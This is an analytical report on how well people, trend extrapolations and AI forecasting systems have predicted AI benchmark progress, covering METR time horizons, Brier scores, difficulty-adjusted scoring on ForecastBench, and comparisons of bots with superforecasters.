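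Even on a fixed set of tasks, equal steps on the scale may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how much harder longer tasks are for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth from GPT-4 (under 4 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an hour) may therefore have come from this easier range. But the growth over the next nine months, from one hour to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, was outside that range, and the doubling time was still under four months.

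#### Too few data points

A new benchmark has only a few scores, so a forecast can depend almost entirely on which ones the forecaster uses. For FrontierMath, an S-curve through the records of November 2024 (2%) and December 2025 (40.7%), with a ceiling of 100%, gives 89% for September 2026. If the curve starts from o3's 24% in December 2024 instead, it gives 55%. According to Todd, the actual score in September 2026 was 94%.

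The curve from the earlier point was the better forecast here. But a curve fitted to only two points cannot show how far scores typically fall from it, so it provides no reliable prediction interval.

### What human judgement added

Forecasters beat the curve when they knew something about what had produced the scores. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for RE-Bench, 1.1, was much closer to the result than the curve's 0.73. Respondents with high forecasts expected developers to work hard on tasks of this type and reasoning models to do well on them. Neither consideration was in the data Pimpale and colleagues had. In 2022, Steinhardt likewise did better than a straight line on MATH by assuming that progress would slow after Minerva.

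Other adjustments made forecasts worse. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a METR time horizon of 8 hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, between the 1.6 and 2.4 hours that the seven-month and four-month trends gave for its release date. In early 2026, Metaculus users' forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was too high, while the previous year's trend was almost exactly right.

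Expecting fast AI progress in general doesn't improve much on a formula either. AI Futures Project staff members did particularly well on Cybench in the 2025 survey, where most people guessed too low. But the AI Futures Project reports that three of them got their worst results by expecting too much progress, one on SWE-bench Verified and two on RE-Bench.

Several experienced forecasters chose a rate between METR's two trends. Todd often did so in early 2025, and his forecasts were too low. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) had also been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, halfway between the trends' 7 and 4 months. In April 2026 they shortened it to 4 or 4.5 months, partly because METR had changed its tasks and partly because new models had kept to the faster trend.

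Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was also a compromise. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this because growth might have sped up. If the record at the end of 2025 had doubled every four months, it would have reached 39 hours by the end of 2026, close to the work week that METR reported in November.

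## Are AI questions harder, or are forecasters worse at them?

In 2023, the Metaculus community's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.207 on AI questions and 0.126 on all questions. This gap could arise because AI questions are harder, because forecasters are worse at AI than at other subjects, or both. Forecasts from trend lines and from people often missed the same AI results, which suggests that some of these questions are hard for any method.

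### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison would have the same people forecast AI and other subjects over similar horizons, and would adjust for question difficulty. The Metaculus figures fall short on all three counts, because users choose which questions to answer and questions stay open for different lengths of time. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came closer, because its participants forecast AI, energy and weapons in the same months and for similar dates. However, only four of the resolved outcomes concerned AI.

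Question difficulty matters a lot because scores usually vary more between questions than between forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven AI models and attributes 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports that difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance on ForecastBench questions.

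A simple way to adjust for difficulty is to compare forecasters with others who answered the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation, so that nobody gains by choosing easy questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts.

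Like Metaculus's peer scores, these methods rank forecasters against each other, so they cannot show that everyone forecasts a subject badly. Distinguishing hard questions from poor forecasting requires evidence from outside the group, such as much better results on the same questions from a formula or a better-informed group.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets ("market questions"), and half are template questions about data series such as share prices or the number of riots in a country ("dataset questions"). Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable.

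Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe two ways of estimating difficulty. For dataset questions, they treat each squared error as the sum of two parts, the difficulty of the question and the forecaster's general level of skill, and look for the values that fit all the errors best. The adjusted score is then the average, over the questions a forecaster answered, of

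squared error − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions

Suppose three events all happen. Forecaster A gave 80% to the first and 60% to the second. Forecaster B gave 70% to the second and 50% to the third.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Raw Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of A | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Squared error of B | – | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
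| Estimated difficulty | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.285 | | |

On the one event that both forecast, B's squared error was 0.07 lower. The method treats this gap as a difference in skill, with A 0.035 above their midpoint and B 0.035 below it. Removing these skill effects from the errors gives the event difficulties in the bottom row, which average 0.138. A's adjusted score is 0.138 + 0.035 ≈ 0.17, and B's is 0.138 − 0.035 ≈ 0.10. A had the better raw score only because event 1 was easy and event 3 was hard.

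The result depends entirely on event 2, where B may have been lucky. It also assumes that each forecaster's skill is the same on every question. If A is good at elections and bad at AI, A's adjusted score depends on how many questions of each kind A answered.

The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 resolved questions, compared with 0.1003 for the market, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, to this difference gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of about 0.060.

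In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, the ranking by adjusted scores correlated with the true ranking at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment is therefore good for comparing forecasters but less suitable for comparing subjects, because an AI question on which traders were badly wrong counts as difficult even if a specialist could have known the answer.

### Accuracy on general questions

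The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench are a useful baseline for accuracy on general questions. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters made forecasts on 200 questions, with an average of eight people per question. Karger and colleagues reported a raw Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast. In October 2025, the superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted score was 0.081, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

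The leaderboard now uses the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the superforecasters scored 70.6 in early 2026 (a Brier score of 0.086) and the two best AI systems scored 67.9 (0.103). On market questions alone, as of 11 August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and a system from Cassi AI scored 76.6.

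These numbers can change even when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3 in April and fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts. The average difficulty of the question pool had risen by 36.9%, and the method adds that average to everyone's score.

Comparing the superforecasters' 0.081 with the Metaculus community's 0.207 on AI would be misleading. About half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and when an event's true probability is 3%, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of only 0.03. The ForecastBench questions that have resolved also tend to have short horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A forecaster who is no weaker on AI than on other topics would therefore still score worse on the Metaculus AI questions.

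### Four explanations for worse AI scores

#### Outcomes nearer 50%

If AI events are simply more uncertain than others, forecasts of them should be well calibrated, and better-informed people should have little advantage. The Metaculus community's AI forecasts passed a rough calibration test, but uninformative forecasts can pass it too.

Some of the community's error was avoidable, since Metaculus's weighted forecast did better than the plain median of the same people's forecasts on the same questions. Unless this was luck, the forecasts contained information that the median did not use.

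The base rate, or the share of events that happened, explains little of the gap. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored only about 0.02 worse in Grilo's AI category than on Metaculus's main feed. On Manifold, AI ranked near the middle of 100 topics after correcting for the base rate.

Poor forecasting could explain the whole gap only if the errors were very large. A forecast that differs by d from the best probability the evidence supports adds d² to the expected Brier score. To add 0.081, the difference between the community's two scores, forecasts on AI would have to be off by about 28 percentage points (√0.081 ≈ 0.28), even if forecasts on other subjects were perfect. On a typical question, forecasters would have to say 50% when the evidence supported 22% or 78%. Errors that large are possible but seem unlikely across the whole set of questions, so much of the gap is probably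 due to AI questions having more uncertain outcomes.

#### Longer horizons

In Grilo's figures, the community still did much worse on AI questions when horizons were equal, at one month before resolution. This suggests that long horizons do not fully explain the gap, though the comparison included only 40 AI questions. Prieto also found no effect of horizon in the Metaculus tournament, but could not rule out a large one.

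The length of a forecast matters more for quantities that grow exponentially, because a small error in the growth rate compounds. This helps explain why the seven-month trend for the METR time horizon fell further behind over time, but it doesn't explain why yes-or-no questions about AI had worse scores a month before they resolved.

#### Sudden jumps

Jumps in capability should produce a few very large errors, close together in time, in both human forecasts and trend extrapolations. The MATH forecasts fit this pattern, since the Minerva result accounted for most of the error in 2022. So do the FrontierMath forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3, and the accurate forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks, where fewer surprises of this size occurred after most people had answered.

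The question was hard because nobody outside Google could easily have known when Minerva would appear. But scores on earlier language benchmarks had also jumped, so forecasters erred in stating intervals too narrow to allow for another jump.

This error is hard to see in Brier scores. Suppose a jump occurs on 15% of benchmark questions. A forecaster who always gives it a 15% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.128, while one who always gives it 2% has an expected score of 0.144. That difference is too small to detect with a few dozen questions, even though the second forecaster underestimates the frequency of jumps by a factor of more than seven.

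#### Lack of technical knowledge

If forecasters lack technical knowledge, specialists should beat generalists on the same questions. AI experts did beat generalists on the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament. But machine learning researchers were close to chance at picking the better of two methods, and most of the experts who forecast the result of METR's trial expected AI to speed programmers up, but it slowed them down. In the expert panel's 2026 survey, the superforecasters expected the METR time horizon to grow faster than the experts did, and the latest measurements are closer to the superforecasters' forecasts.

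A fine-tuned language model beat the researchers' majority vote on the same pairs of methods. The comparison covered only 45 pairs, so it is weak evidence that the researchers missed something they could have known.

Knowing the latest results may help more than general expertise. Some superforecasters in 2022 seem not to have known that Minerva had already raised the MATH record. AI Digest showed its respondents the current records, and their forecasts were much more accurate. But they also followed AI more closely than most people, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing the records.

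### Random error and a lean toward too little progress

Forecasts can be inaccurate because they miss in both directions or because they lean in one direction. The average squared error is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

A consistent bias shows up in the first part. It is clearer evidence of poor forecasting than random error is, because forecasters could correct it once they knew about it.

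In the AI Digest survey, the forecast errors on the five benchmarks were −6%, +27%, −43%, −26% and −2% of the actual rise. The average error was −10%, so the forecasts slightly underestimated progress overall. This bias accounts for only 15% of the mean squared error (100 out of 659). Raising every forecast by a tenth of the actual rise would have improved three of them, made the SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath forecasts worse, and left most of the squared error.

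By contrast, Hypermind's four MATH forecasts from August 2021, for 2022 to 2025, were all too low by about 38 points or more, provided the later records counted under the contest's rules. By the formula above, nearly all of the error comes from a consistent lean toward low forecasts. But the same people made all four forecasts at the same time, before the same jump in scores, so the four misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

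Better evidence that forecasters err in one direction comes from separate groups and years. Metaculus users in the tournament, both groups in the 2022 risk tournament, and the experts who forecast LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025 all underestimated progress on most of the benchmarks they were asked about. But Metaculus users overestimated computing power and the number of papers, and experts overestimated how much AI would help programmers and laboratory novices. Pooling all of these questions makes the opposite errors partly cancel out and look like random error.

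### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems could provide another test, because the same system can answer thousands of questions on every subject, at the same horizons and with the same effort. If a system is as accurate as superforecasters in general but much worse on AI questions, those questions are probably harder. If it stays accurate on the AI questions that people forecast badly, people are probably missing something.

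The test requires systems that are good at forecasting general questions, and people disagree about whether today's systems match the best humans. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system, the statistical test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't rule out a real difference. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time.

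Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It argued that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little. About halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions, but this is less than the continuous teamwork that Good Judgment recommends.

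Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at about the same time, which avoids the need for a difficulty adjustment. Its FutureEval tournament in spring 2026 had 99 questions that both a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered. Metaculus scored the teams with

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They typically gave the outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' score had been −20.03, which corresponds to about 18% less.

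The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that the best people and the best bots are too close to tell apart, and guesses that bots are slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. Both sets of results are compatible with a small human lead or none.

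#### Copied prices

ForecastBench's tournament shows participants a market price for each market question, usually from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied every price would have a Brier Index of 70.93 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher and Cassi AI's system scored 5.67 points higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters did when Dominus tested them on their own.

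ForecastBench also ran its own models with and without the market price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, still lower than they would have scored by copying the price. Most of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from other people's forecasts. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so access to them did not give AI systems an unfair advantage in the comparison.

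A system can also get a good score without copying. Murphy compared a forecasting system with a rule that used market prices for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. The system's overall index was 3.4 points higher, a significant difference. Its lead came mainly from dataset questions, and it was not significantly better than the market price on market questions.

An AI system that copies market prices cannot show whether people forecast AI badly, because if traders underestimate the next benchmark score, the system will too. A useful test would use systems that had no access to human forecasts, but those are generally much less accurate.

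### Results by topic

Nobody appears to have published these results for AI questions alone. Karger and colleagues used a language model to label ForecastBench questions by subject, but their main results distinguish only between market and dataset questions. Metaculus included AI among its FutureEval categories but reported scores by question format. The bots averaged −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical ones.

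Other studies use broader categories. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models questions from Polymarket without any news or prices. On questions about events after mid-2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 across all subjects and between 0.159 and 0.190 on science and technology. These scores give no sign that technology is unusually hard for them. But the science and technology category had at most 95 questions, so its scores are uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction, and scores on the AI questions could be much worse than the rest.

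*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) includes only 25 technology questions. Claude 3.7 scored 0.25 on them, compared with 0.12 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports. The models did worse on the technology questions when given recent news articles.

The data for a better test probably exist. Some AI systems have answered more than 3,000 market questions on ForecastBench that have since resolved. If one in twenty concerned AI, that would be about 150 questions. Assuming that scores on single questions typically vary by about 0.2, the average over 150 would be uncertain by about plus or minus 0.03. That is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one on Metaculus in 2023, although the uncertainty would be somewhat larger because many AI questions depend on the same few model releases. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which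 would allow the same comparison between AI questions and other questions for human forecasters.
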